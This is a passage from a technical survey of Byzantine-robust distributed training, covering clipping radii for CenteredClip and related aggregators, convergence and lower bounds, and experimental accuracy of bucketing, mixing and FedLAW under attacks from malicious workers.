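The constant 𝓛 is the smoothness constant of the loss, which means that each training example's gradient changes by at most 𝓛 times the distance the model moves. In the earlier one-parameter model, the two examples had gradients x + 1 and 3x − 1, so 𝓛 = 3. If x moves from 0.3 to 0.1, the honest changes are −0.2 and −0.6, and the radius is 1.2. If the step is ten times shorter, the changes and the radius are also ten times smaller. The server never clips an honest change here, and an attacker who reports 1,000 has no more influence than one who reports the radius.

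The current round's vectors don't affect the radius λ, but past attacks can, because λ depends on the step, which is the learning rate γ times the previous gradient estimate. If every sampled worker in a round is Byzantine and the rule's output is never longer than its longest input, the attackers can lengthen the estimate by a factor of at most 1 + 2𝓛γ. With γ = 0.01/𝓛 this is 2 per cent per round, so 100 such rounds in a row would lengthen the estimate, and with it the radius, at most about sevenfold.

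This is enough for Malinovsky and colleagues to prove convergence even if the server samples a single worker in most rounds. They tested the method with 15 honest and five Byzantine workers, sampling four at a time. The attackers behaved honestly except when they formed a majority of the sample, in about one round in 31, and then they pushed the model back to its starting point. Training made no progress without clipping, but converged to the exact solution with it. The clipping radius was a multiple of the step length, and every multiple they tried worked, though some slowed convergence.

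The radius λ limits the length of honest changes, not their spread. If every worker computes the change on the same full dataset, all honest changes are equal and their spread is zero, but λ is still positive. CenteredClip with this radius would therefore not be agnostic. The method is agnostic because of the rule it applies after clipping.

Compression can also make the radius much larger. To save bandwidth, workers may send a random 1 per cent of a vector's entries, multiplied by 100 so that the average stays correct. Honest vectors can then be up to 100 times as long. A second version of the theorem therefore sets λ = 100𝓛‖x_new − x_old‖. The server then never clips honest workers, but a Byzantine majority can send vectors 50 times as long as the first radius allows without being clipped.

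Malinovsky and colleagues suggest a similar radius for other training methods. The server clips the difference between each worker's vector and the previous output to a tunable multiple of the last step's length. If it then averages the clipped differences, the result is one update of CenteredClip. In their experiments on handwritten digits, where workers used momentum, adding such clipping to medians with bucketing did not hurt performance and often improved it.

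However, smoothness only limits how much a gradient changes for the same training examples. Fresh gradients and their running averages also contain noise, which doesn't shrink with the step. Halving the learning rate halves the radius but not the noise in a new gradient. Malinovsky and colleagues leave a proof for momentum to future work. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026), the thesis of the paper's first author, returns to the variance-reduced method and includes an analysis without full-batch gradients.

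### Vectors that arrive one at a time

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model each time a worker delivers a gradient, so that fast workers need not wait for slow ones. It has to process each vector before the others arrive, so it cannot rank distances. Otsuka and colleagues call the centre and radius "side information" because the server must fix both before it sees the vectors they apply to. Their impossibility result shows that the server needs such information if it averages separately processed vectors.

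In the Throttle method, a round lasts until every worker has delivered at least one gradient. The server processes each worker's first gradient with a robust rule and gives that worker's later gradients rapidly shrinking weights, so attackers gain little by sending many. The clipping centre is the average of the previous round's processed first gradients, scaled down to length G if it is longer, where G is the maximum length of an honest gradient. The convergence proof uses a clipping radius of 2G throughout.

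They also propose a new rule, the centred truncated mean, which drops distant vectors instead of shortening them:

v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v), where the sum runs over the vectors with ‖xᵢ − v‖ ≤ R.

In the example with nine honest workers around 10, one attacker at 1,000, a centre of 9 and a radius of 5, this rule gives 9.9, compared with 10.4 for one update of CenteredClip. But if the attacker sends 14, which is exactly 5 from the centre, both rules give 10.4.

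The guarantee resembles that of CenteredClip. Suppose the honest vectors are independent and their expected squared distance from the centre is at most D². With a radius of R = D/√δ, the expected squared error is at most 10δD². Dropping honest vectors outside the radius shifts the average by at most D²/R = √δ·D, or a quarter of that if they are shortened instead. Attackers inside the radius can shift the average by at most δR, which is also √δ·D. If D² is at most Kρ² for a constant K, the rule is a robust aggregator with c = 10K.

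But the rule requires the value of D, so it is not agnostic. A fixed R also fails when the honest vectors get closer together, as a fixed τ does. The server could base R on distances from the previous round, but the proof would then need a bound on how quickly honest gradients change between rounds.

A single Byzantine worker can also delay any such revision by never sending anything. The server replaces its side information only at the end of a round, and it uses the old centre and radius until then.

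In an experiment on handwritten digits where five of the 25 workers were Byzantine, Throttle reached about 60 per cent accuracy under an attack called Empire, while a buffered method with momentum reached 96 per cent. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum to Throttle and tuning its clipping radius would narrow the gap.

### What each radius requires

| Radius | Computed from | Quantities the server must know | Participation |
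|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances, for CenteredClip | this round's vectors and a centre | f | all workers, fewer than a third Byzantine |
| Adaptive robust clipping | this round's vectors | f | all workers, fewer than half Byzantine |
| Step-proportional clipping | the model's last step | 𝓛 and δ | a few workers in most rounds, more in the rest |
| Centred truncated mean | D, fixed in advance | D, δ and a centre | one vector at a time, each worker at least once per round |

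The first two radii need no estimate of any length. The others require the server to know 𝓛 or D, and neither is easy to obtain for a neural network. An 𝓛 that holds for every training example and every model may be far larger than the value needed near the current model. If the server measured 𝓛 from workers' gradients instead, the result would again depend on vectors from attackers.

When all workers report to the server, there is therefore little reason to set the clipping radius by hand, as the bucketing paper did with τ = 10/(1 − β). With partial participation, a radius proportional to the step has a proof only for variance-reduced training. No choice of radius has yet been proven to work for momentum with noisy gradients and occasional Byzantine majorities.

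## What the aggregation bound gives for training

A robust aggregator limits the server's error in each round, but training takes thousands of rounds, and small errors add up if attackers push in the same direction every round.

Suppose the loss is ½x², so the gradient at x is x, and the server's estimate of it is off by 0.3 in each round. If the sign of the error is random and the learning rate is 0.01, the model ends up about 0.02 from the optimum, and a smaller learning rate brings it closer. If attackers make every error equal to −0.3, the model settles at x = 0.3, where the estimated gradient is zero, regardless of the learning rate.

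Two attacks from 2019 and 2020 use this principle. In "A little is enough", by Baruch and colleagues, attackers send the honest mean minus a small multiple of the honest standard deviation. In inner product manipulation, by Xie and colleagues, attackers send a small negative multiple of the honest mean. The noise in honest gradients masks both attacks, so the server cannot reliably detect them in a single round. Karimireddy and colleagues call such attacks time-coupled.

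### Why the server must remember who sent what

We can estimate how much aggregation error raises a μ-strongly convex loss, which curves upwards at least as fast as (μ/2)‖x‖² in every direction. If workers with identical data send plain gradients, ρ² is 2σ² and the bound allows a squared error of 2cδσ². On the loss (μ/2)x², a constant error of length e shifts the model by e/μ and raises the loss by e²/(2μ), so the excess loss can reach cδσ²/μ.

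A better aggregation rule can reduce only the constant factor in the error. In the 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every permutation-invariant method has an error of order δσ²/μ on some problem, however long it runs. A method is permutation-invariant if reordering the workers' gradients within each round doesn't change its output. The medians, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property. Both repairs have it too, because bucketing shuffles the vectors and CenteredClip stores its last output but not which worker sent which vector.

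The proof compares two problems, illustrated here with 320 workers, δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and μ = 1. In the first problem, every worker is honest, and each worker's gradient is x − 7.75 with probability 1/60 and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 0.13, so the best model is x = 0.13. In the second problem, the honest gradient is always x, so the best model is x = 0. Each round, the 32 Byzantine workers send as many copies of x − 7.75 as would appear by chance in the first problem, about five on average.

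This imitation fails only if a round happens to require more than 32 copies. The proof shows that, with probability at least one half, this never happens in 1,000 rounds. In that case, the server receives the same lists of gradients in both problems, apart from their order, so a permutation-invariant method must return the same model for both.

A server that tracked individual workers over many rounds could tell the two problems apart. In the first, every worker's gradients average about x − 0.13. In the second, the honest workers average exactly x. If the attackers share the work equally, each of them sends the unusual value in a sixth of the rounds and averages x − 1.29. Worker momentum puts this history into the vectors that workers send. Attackers can still send false averages, but these are harder to hide because the honest vectors are much less noisy.

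### From one step to a convergence rate

Momentum is a running average that includes gradients from earlier models, so it lags behind the gradient at the current model. The convergence proof must bound this lag as well as the aggregation error.

Let m̂_t be the server's output in round t, m̄_t the average of the honest workers' running averages, and η the learning rate. The server updates x_t = x_{t−1} − ηm̂_t. Assume that the loss f is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. Then

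f(x_t) ≤ f(x_{t−1}) − η∇f(x_{t−1}) · m̂_t + (Lη²/2)‖m̂_t‖².

If η is at most 1/L, the last term is at most (η/2)‖m̂_t‖², and completing the square gives

f(x_t) ≤ f(x_{t−1}) − (η/2)‖∇f(x_{t−1})‖² + (η/2)‖m̂_t − ∇f(x_{t−1})‖².

The loss falls unless the server's output is too far from the true gradient. That distance has two sources, the aggregation error m̂_t − m̄_t and the remaining error e_t = m̄_t − ∇f(x_{t−1}), which combines lag and noise. Splitting the last term into these two errors bounds it by η‖m̂_t − m̄_t‖² + η‖e_t‖². By the aggregator's guarantee, the expected value of ‖m̂_t − m̄_t‖² is at most cδρ_t².

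To control the lag, the proof sets α = 8Lη, so that a model that moves in smaller steps averages over more rounds. In the long run, E‖e_t‖² then adds up to at most a quarter of the squared gradient, a quarter of the aggregation error, and 5ασ²/n. After subtracting the quarter of the squared gradient from the half in the descent step, a quarter is left. Adding up T rounds bounds the average squared gradient by roughly

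4F₀/(ηT) + 5cδρ² + 20ασ²/n,

where F₀ is the initial loss minus the lowest achievable loss and ρ² is the long-run honest spread. Smaller steps make the first term larger, but they also permit a smaller α, which reduces the noise in the other two.

With the best step size, the theorem in Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing paper says that the average of E‖∇f(x)‖² over T rounds is of order

cδζ² + σ√(LF₀(cδ + 1/n)/T) + LF₀/T.

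The last two terms go to zero as training continues. If the workers' data are identical, ζ² is zero and the whole bound goes to zero, so training with momentum is not subject to the lower bound for permutation-invariant methods. The 2021 paper had already proved this case.

Without attackers, the noise term shrinks as workers join, because it contains 1/n. With attackers, it contains cδ + 1/n instead, and cδ soon dominates as n grows. For 100 workers, 1/n is 0.01. If the server allows for δ = 0.1 and uses bucketing with a geometric median (c ≈ 18), cδ + 1/n is about 1.8, so reducing the noise term to a given level takes about 180 times as many rounds as without attackers. With the adaptive Huber estimator of Gaucher and colleagues (c ≈ 1.4), it takes about 15 times as many. These ratios ignore numerical constants in the theorem.

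The 2021 paper by Karimireddy and colleagues also gives a form of momentum that converges faster, in which workers correct their running averages for the model's movement. For identical data, the bound is then of order (Lσ√(cδ + 1/n)/T)^(2/3). Making it ten times smaller takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for the noise term under ordinary momentum.

### Different data leave a floor

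When workers hold different data, the term cδζ² remains no matter how long training lasts. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order δζ², even if it stores every vector from every worker.

Suppose there are 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 1. Ten workers have the loss ½x² − 3.16x and ninety have the loss ½x². If all are honest, the best model is x = 0.316. If the ten are Byzantine and invented their loss, the best model is x = 0. The ten behave identically in both cases in every round, so neither history nor more data can distinguish the cases. The best compromise is x = 0.158, where the squared gradient is 0.025 in both cases. For general δ and ζ, the proof gives δζ²/4.

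The upper and lower bounds have the same order in δ and ζ², but their constants differ greatly. The convergence proof gives a floor of 60cδζ², which is 240c times the lower bound, or more than 300 times even with c = 1.4.

### When the workers' disagreement fades

The lower bound assumes that honest workers' true gradients still differ at the best model. In the overparameterised case described earlier, the variance of these gradients is at most B²‖∇f(x)‖², so it shrinks with the gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the squared gradient then goes to zero at the same rate as for identical data, up to a constant factor. This is possible only if the aggregation error shrinks with the gradients.

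In this case ρ_t² contains a running average of B²‖∇f‖² over past rounds, multiplied by 12. After the proof adds up the rounds, the aggregation error contributes 15cδB² times the squared gradient. The descent step provides a quarter of the squared gradient to pay for it. Progress is therefore certain if 15cδB² is less than 1/4, or

B² < 1/(60cδ).

An agnostic aggregator meets its bound at each new ρ_t² without further information, but an aggregator with a fixed clipping radius does not. In the earlier example with τ = 31.6, attackers can cancel any honest gradient shorter than 3.16, so training stops once the gradients are that short.

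The condition on B² is demanding. The table shows the condition for δ = 0.1, using the constants from earlier sections. The last column gives B, which limits the typical difference between one worker's gradient and the average gradient, as a fraction of the average gradient's length.

| Rule | c | Largest B² | Largest B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenteredClip, 2021 theorem | 4,000 | 1/24,000 | 0.6% |
| Geometric median with buckets of two | 18 | 1/107 | 10% |
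| Trimmed mean | 4.2 | 1/25 | 20% |
| Huber estimator, adaptive threshold | 1.4 | 1/9 | 34% |

With c = 4,000, honest workers would have to agree almost perfectly throughout training. Part of this strictness comes from the proof, which bounds the squared distance between two workers by 12 times the running average. Without gradient noise, a factor of about 2 is enough, and this raises the limit sixfold, to roughly 1/(10cδ), or 0.7 for the Huber estimator.

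Some limit is unavoidable, though. Suppose ten honest workers train ten parameters, and worker j's loss is ½(xⱼ − aⱼ)², so only that worker has data about parameter j. Setting each xⱼ to aⱼ minimizes every worker's loss, yet B² is 9. Now a Byzantine eleventh worker claims a different target for parameter 10. The server would receive the same information if that worker were honest and worker 10 were Byzantine. No method can find the right model in both cases, even though the disagreement between honest workers vanishes at the solution in each.

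Karimireddy and colleagues remark that the condition is not very restrictive in practice, because one can choose a smaller B² and cover the remaining disagreement with a constant ζ². But this brings back the floor. If the true B² is 4 and the gradient's length is at most 10, lowering B² to 1/108 requires a ζ² of about 400. With c = 18 and δ = 0.1, the floor of 60cδζ² is then about 43,000, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the gradient's squared length, which is never more than 100.

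### CenteredClip in the same theorem

The bucketing paper states its convergence theorem for agnostic rules. CenteredClip is not agnostic, but the paper presents the theorem as a unified analysis that also covers it.

When heterogeneity is bounded by ζ², this gap is manageable, because a server that knew σ², ζ² and α could calculate every round's radius in advance. In the overparameterised case, ρ_t² also depends on the expected squared gradients at all earlier models, and Karimireddy and colleagues concede that an aggregator cannot know this value. The adaptive Huber estimator does not need it. However, there is still no proof that the 2021 version of CenteredClip, with a radius fixed in advance, converges to an exact solution in this setting.

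### Byz-VR-MARINA

Byz-VR-MARINA, the variance-reduced method of Gorbunov and colleagues, has workers send changes in gradients, which they compress to save bandwidth. Each worker has N training examples. A round works as follows:

1. The server decides at random whether this is a full round, which happens with a small probability p. It sends the decision and its current gradient estimate g_k to the workers.
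2. The workers update the model to x_{k+1} = x_k − γg_k, where γ is the step size.
3. In a full round, each honest worker sends its gradient on all N examples. In an ordinary round, it draws b examples, computes how much their average gradient changed between x_k and x_{k+1}, compresses this difference and sends it.
4. In an ordinary round, the server adds g_k to every difference it receives. In either case it then applies an agnostic robust aggregator, and the output is g_{k+1}.

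The compression Q may be random, but Q(x) must equal x on average and satisfy E‖Q(x) − x‖² ≤ ω‖x‖². Sending a random tenth of the entries, multiplied by ten, gives ω = 9. The server can also ban any worker that sends more entries than the scheme allows, which catches careless attackers.

Gorbunov and colleagues suggest p = min(b/N, 1/(1 + ω)), so that the occasional full rounds don't account for most of the computation or communication. With 10,000 examples per worker, batches of 100 and ω = 9, about one round in 100 is full.

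The spread among honest workers changes abruptly between full and ordinary rounds. In a full round it is about 2ζ². In an ordinary round g_k is the same for everyone, so workers differ only in their reported changes, and the spread is at most a constant times ‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖². In the earlier one-parameter model, with example gradients x + 1 and 3x − 1, if x moves by 0.2, a worker with a batch of one reports a change of size 0.2 or 0.6, and ρ² is 0.08. If x moves by 0.02, ρ² is 0.0008. In a full round ρ² is zero, because both workers use the same two examples.

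An agnostic rule adapts to these changes without new settings. In ordinary rounds, its squared error is proportional to the squared step, and the proof for the attack-free method has an unused negative term that is also proportional to the squared step. With a small enough γ, this term offsets the aggregation error. It could not offset an error that stayed constant while the steps shrank. Given the smoothness constants, a server could calculate a clipping radius from each step, as Malinovsky and colleagues later did, but an agnostic rule does not need those constants.

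Earlier combinations had weaker guarantees. Byrd-SAGA (Wu et al., 2020) combined the variance-reduced method SAGA with the geometric median. Because SAGA's analysis relies on estimates that are correct on average, which the median does not provide, the proven rate was much worse than SAGA's even without attackers. BROADCAST (Zhu and Ling, 2021) added compression, but for a problem with L/μ = 1,000 its theorem requires ω to be below 10⁻⁷, which allows almost no compression.

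### The rate and the price of compression

After K rounds, Gorbunov and colleagues pick one of the past models at random and prove that its expected squared gradient is at most

2Φ₀/(γ(K + 1)) + 24cδζ²/p,

where Φ₀ is the initial excess loss plus a term for any error in the first gradient estimate. The first part shrinks like 1/K, so a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many rounds. If the data are identical and the excess loss is at most ‖∇f‖²/(2μ), as it is for every μ-strongly convex loss, the model approaches the exact solution geometrically.

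Attackers still slow training, because the proof needs a smaller γ when cδ is large. For identical data and no compression, the number of rounds is proportional to

1 + √(cδN²/b³ + N/(b²n)),

ignoring constants. With N = 10,000, b = 100 and n = 100, this is 1.1 for δ = 0 and about 14 for cδ = 1.8.

The second part of the bound is the floor, which is proportional to 1/p. With p = 0.01, the floor is 2,400cδζ², compared with 60cδζ² for momentum. Compression raises the floor only if 1 + ω exceeds N/b. In this example, workers can send as little as 1 per cent of the entries without affecting p. If they send 0.1 per cent, p falls to 0.001 and the floor becomes ten times higher.

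However, the factor 1/p seems to come from the proof and not from the method. Different data affect the estimate only in full rounds, where its squared error is at most 4cδζ². Ordinary rounds add errors that depend on the step. Let E_k be the expected squared error of g_k. Treating the two kinds of round separately gives

E_{k+1} ≤ (1 − p/2)E_k + 4pcδζ² + terms proportional to the squared step.

Full rounds are rare, but each one replaces the old error with a new one, so p appears in both the rate at which error is added and the rate at which it is removed, and it cancels. The rest of the proof then gives a floor of 8cδζ² at any level of compression. Compression would still increase the number of rounds needed, since a larger ω requires a smaller γ.

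### How close these rates are to optimal

The δζ² lower bound limits the final accuracy but not the speed. Shi and colleagues studied both in 2025, using the coefficient κ, which bounds an aggregator's squared error by κ times the variance of the honest vectors. They count queries, where one query means that every honest worker computes one stochastic gradient. For general smooth losses, the length of the gradient cannot fall below order √κ·ζ. Getting within ε of that floor takes at least on the order of

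LF₀κσ²/ε⁴ + LF₀σ²/((1 − δ)nε⁴) + LF₀/ε²

queries. The 2022 momentum method reaches the same floor and the same three terms, plus some extra ones. A new method by Shi and colleagues with variance reduction removes the extra terms, up to logarithmic factors.

The first term does not contain n, so more workers cannot reduce it. To see where the corresponding term for strongly convex losses comes from, suppose the true gradient is 2ε and each honest worker averages k stochastic gradients. The variance of the honest vectors is then about σ²/k, and a rule with coefficient κ may make a squared error of κσ²/k. As long as this is at least 4ε², the rule may return 0, and the model never changes. So k must be at least κσ²/(4ε²). With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, this is about 700 stochastic gradients per worker for the adaptive Huber estimator and 12,700 for a median.

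For strongly convex losses, the upper and lower bounds do not fully match. Shi and colleagues use Nesterov's acceleration, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, and describe their methods as optimal up to logarithmic factors. But the floor they list exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(L/μ), and the noise terms exceed it by a factor of (L/μ)^(3/2). If L/μ is 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000.

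These lower bounds also concern the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular aggregator may do better than its κ suggests. The 2022 bound of δζ² applies even to the best rule. In 2018, Alistarh and colleagues proved a lower bound of order δ²σ²/ε² + σ²/(nε²) for strongly convex problems with identical data and bounded gradients, which holds whichever rule the designer chooses. For small δ, its first term is far smaller than the κσ²/ε² of Shi and colleagues, since κ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ).

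Comparing values of κ also shows how much bucketing and mixing improve the training guarantee. If 1 per cent of workers are Byzantine, the guarantee for a median alone allows a final squared gradient of order 4ζ². Adding either bucketing or mixing lowers this bound to about 0.4ζ².

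## Measured accuracy with and without the repairs

Convergence bounds cover every possible attack, so they can be far too pessimistic about a particular run, while experiments cover only the attacks that someone tried. Most experiments on CenteredClip and bucketing train image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10 per cent.

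### The MNIST experiments in the bucketing paper

Karimireddy and colleagues first tested the standard rules with no attackers. They unbalanced the MNIST training and test sets so that each digit had about half as many examples as the one before. Then they sorted the training data by label and divided it equally among 24 workers (the appendix gives 24, the main text 20). About twelve workers held only the most common digit, while the five rarest digits together made up less than one worker's share.

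The other experiment used balanced data, again sorted by label, with 20 honest workers and five Byzantine ones. The Byzantine workers used the mimic attack, in which they all copy one honest worker. To choose that worker, they observe the honest vectors for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which the vectors vary most, and pick a worker far out in that direction. Each digit fills about two of the 20 honest workers, so five copies raise the weight of one digit from 10 per cent to about 28 per cent.

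Neither experiment used momentum. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over the last 150 rounds and three random seeds. "Pairs" means bucketing with s = 2.

| Rule | Unbalanced data, no attackers | With pairs | Mimic attack | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
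| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| CenteredClip | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The two most common digits make up about 75 per cent of the unbalanced test set, and the three most common about 87 per cent. The models trained with the medians therefore learned little beyond two digits. Bucketing helped a lot, but the scores after bucketing may overstate what the models learned. A model that recognised the five most common digits perfectly and never recognised the other five would score about 97 per cent, which is roughly what the geometric median reached with pairs. Accuracy for each digit would have been more informative.

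Krum did worst under the mimic attack. The copied worker has five neighbours at distance zero, which lowers the sum of distances that Krum minimises. Bucketing in pairs raised Krum's accuracy by 16 points but left it almost 40 points below the plain average. Up to five of the thirteen buckets (38 per cent) can be contaminated, but the proof for Krum covers only shares below 25 per cent.

No rule beat the plain average by a meaningful margin in either experiment. The tests therefore measured how much accuracy the robust rules lose by mishandling honest data, and how much of that loss bucketing recovers. They did not measure protection against attacks that ruin an average. CenteredClip may have scored near-perfectly because its radius of 10 was too large to clip anything, which would make it equivalent to a plain average.

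Karimireddy and colleagues tested stronger attacks on the label-sorted data, again with five Byzantine workers among 25. The attackers reversed their gradients, trained on wrong labels, copied a worker, or used one of the two time-coupled attacks, "A little is enough" and inner product manipulation. In the plotted accuracies, bucketing improved almost every rule under almost every attack, and momentum alone was not enough against the time-coupled attacks.

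### CIFAR-10 in 2021

In their earlier paper, Karimireddy and colleagues used a harder dataset but gave every worker the same kind of data. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with 25 workers. They compared CenteredClip with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and Krum under reversed gradients, wrong labels and the two time-coupled attacks.

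CenteredClip had the best accuracy in almost every case. With momentum, its accuracy under both time-coupled attacks came very close to that of training without attackers. Without momentum, "A little is enough" caused a significant drop for every rule, including CenteredClip, as expected from the lower bound for methods that ignore which worker sent which vector. The results are accuracy curves from at least two random seeds per setting, so small differences between rules mean little.

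The number of attackers is unclear. The main text gives 11 for inner product manipulation and five for the other three attacks, while the appendix gives 11 for all four. According to the appendix, attackers using "A little is enough" shifted their vectors by about 1.06 standard deviations. The formula for that attack gives 1.06 with 11 attackers among 25 workers, but 0.25 with five. The appendix is therefore probably right, at least for this attack. If so, CenteredClip coped with 44 per cent of workers being Byzantine, although its theorem covers at most 10 per cent.

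A smaller test in the same paper compared CenteredClip with the worker-tracking method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues. Four of ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸, either in round 1 or in round 2,000. The model kept training with CenteredClip, even without momentum. It never recovered with the tracking method, because that method starts excluding a worker only in the round after it sends a suspicious vector, and one such vector was enough to ruin the model.

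### Bucketing against nearest-neighbour mixing

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues compared bucketing with their own repair, nearest-neighbour mixing. Four of 17 workers were Byzantine, and the workers' shares of MNIST differed so much that many workers had examples of only a few digits. All honest workers used momentum. The researchers tested five attacks: the two time-coupled ones (in versions optimised against each defence), reversed gradients, wrong labels and mimic. The table gives the lowest accuracy over the five attacks, averaged over five seeds. Training without attackers reached 98 per cent accuracy.

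| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing had higher worst-case accuracy than bucketing for every rule, by 32 to 36 points. For the geometric median, though, the better repair depended on the attack. Bucketing was slightly ahead of mixing under mimic and wrong labels, and five points ahead under reversed gradients (91.3 per cent against 86.3). Under "A little is enough", the geometric median reached 39.8 per cent with bucketing, 81.3 with mixing and 92.0 without any repair.

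The number of attackers largely explains this. The server used buckets of two, which turns 17 vectors into nine averages. Attackers can contaminate four of these, or 44 per cent, which is twice the share at which the bound for bucketing is best. The sharper bound from the earlier section rises from about 4ρ² without bucketing to about 25ρ² with it, which is a theoretical reason not to use bucketing here. The theory also doesn't guarantee that mixing will help with so many attackers, but it did help in most cases.

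Each score is the highest accuracy a method reached at any point during 800 rounds. A run that peaked early and then collapsed would still score well, so the table may overstate how well the less stable methods perform.

On CIFAR-10, the gap between bucketing and mixing remained large under the "A little is enough" attack, even with only two Byzantine workers among 17. When the workers' data differed moderately, the geometric and coordinate-wise medians with bucketing ended close to 10 per cent accuracy, while every rule with mixing did much better. When the data differed only slightly, the geometric median with bucketing barely reached 30 per cent. When the attack used wrong labels, models trained successfully with both repairs, but usually faster with mixing.

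Allouah and colleagues also measured the aggregation error directly, which few experiments do. In every round on CIFAR-10, they divided the distance between the server's output and the honest average by the standard deviation of the honest vectors. The square of this ratio is the smallest κ for which the error bound would hold in that round. Under both time-coupled attacks, the ratio was lower and steadier with mixing than with bucketing throughout training. Bucketing's unsteadiness is consistent with the objection that a bad shuffle can leave the server with a poor estimate in some rounds.

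### Two hundred clients and up to 40 per cent attackers

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) included both repairs in a larger comparison in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. They trained models with 200 clients (workers in federated learning), of which 10 to 40 per cent were malicious. Their own method, FedLAW, learns a weight for each client along with the model. The weights add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may be above zero. The server adjusts them to reduce the weighted loss that clients report after a trial step. In the experiments, the weights of malicious clients usually fell to zero.

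A number q set how much the clients' data differed. Each training example went to the group of clients for its class with probability q and to another group otherwise. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, in the hardest setting, where q = 0.9 and 40 per cent of clients were malicious. In the backdoor attack, attackers try to teach the model a hidden wrong response to a trigger they chose. Bulyan, an older rule, selects vectors with Krum and then applies a median-like step to them.

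| Rule | Inverse gradient | Backdoor | Double attack | "A little is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 33.0 |
| Geometric median | 10.0 | 59.0 | 10.0 | 22.1 |
| Geometric median with bucketing | 10.0 | 59.7 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| CenteredClip | 10.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 34.1 |
| CenteredClip with bucketing | 10.0 | 56.3 | 46.0 | 31.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.2 | 18.6 | 59.0 | 10.0 |
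| Bulyan with bucketing | 47.2 | 48.0 | 53.6 | 11.7 |
| FedLAW | 59.4 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 28.3 |

CenteredClip failed completely under the inverse-gradient attack, with or without bucketing, at q = 0.9 and also at q = 0.6, where the clients' data were more alike. But with 30 per cent of clients malicious, both versions reached more than 50 per cent accuracy at q = 0.9 and about 67 per cent at q = 0.6.

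A radius τ that is too large would explain the sudden collapse. When honest workers agree, CenteredClip's error is at most δτ/(1 − δ), as given earlier, which is 0.43τ for δ = 0.3 and 0.67τ for δ = 0.4. The output can point backwards once this error exceeds the length of the honest vector. With a radius between 1.5 and 2.3 times that length, CenteredClip would therefore work when 30 per cent of workers are attackers and fail at 40 per cent.

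The explanation holds only if the attackers sent long vectors, which they probably did. At q = 0.6, accuracy with plain averaging fell from 68 to 10 per cent when the malicious share rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Reversed gradients of normal length would only have shortened the average to about 0.6 of its honest length, without changing its direction.

Bucketing could hardly have helped with 40 per cent malicious clients. About 64 per cent of random pairs would contain at least one, and larger buckets would be even more likely to contain one. The formula for the bucket size gives s = 1 here, which means no bucketing. At lower shares of malicious clients, the results follow the trade-off the theory describes. Under the double attack with 20 per cent malicious clients and q = 0.6, bucketing raised the geometric median's accuracy from 65.0 to 70.8 per cent. With 30 per cent and q = 0.9, it lowered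 accuracy from 46.3 to 10.0 per cent. The share of random pairs containing a malicious client would be 36 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second.

FedLAW had the highest accuracy under three of the four attacks in the table. Under the fourth, "A little is enough", CenteredClip was best, and even the plain average beat FedLAW by almost five points. Parsa and colleagues report that on MNIST, FedLAW beat the next-best defence by 3.6 per cent under the inverse-gradient attack with 40 per cent malicious clients. CenteredClip also failed on MNIST under the double attack, with and without bucketing.

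Two features of the study limit what it shows about the repairs. It describes clients that send ordinary gradients, not running averages. If the rival rules received the same gradients, they lacked the momentum their convergence guarantees depend on. The backdoor column gives ordinary test accuracy, which can stay high even if the model has learned the hidden response.

The problem of choosing a length also arises with FedLAW. Its proof assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one, and Parsa and colleagues suggest that the server ensure this by clipping every update at a fixed length.

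### When a plain average is enough

An attacker who can only falsify labels is much weaker than a Byzantine worker. The affected worker still computes a real gradient on its wrongly labelled data, and that gradient is usually about as long as an honest worker's. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports that a plain weighted mean does at least as well as robust rules against label poisoning in networks without a server.

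Suppose six honest workers send 0 and three send 9, so the honest average is 3, and a tenth worker with falsified labels sends −3. The plain average of all ten values is 2.4, an error of 0.6. The median is 0, an error of 3, because it leaves out the 9s from the three honest workers with unusual data.

The mean's advantage depends on the data and the number of poisoned workers. Parsa and colleagues included wrong labels among their attacks, and with 40 per cent malicious clients and q = 0.6 on CIFAR-10, Bulyan was the best established defence. It reached 62.2 per cent accuracy and beat the mean, while FedLAW reached 70.5 per cent.

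### Attacks on CenteredClip's centre

CenteredClip's default centre is its previous output, which workers can infer from the change in the model. Attackers therefore know the centre before they send their vectors. In *Byzantines Can Also Learn from History* (2022), Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. They report that it reduced the test accuracy of CenteredClip and other robust rules by up to 33 per cent in image classification.

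One proposed defence splits the workers into groups and clips one group after another, moving the centre after each. Attackers then cannot know in advance which centre the server will use for their vectors. CenteredClip's good results in the 2021 paper were against attacks that predated the rule, so they are weak evidence of how well it resists attackers who adapt to it.

### Small models and an unmeasured spread

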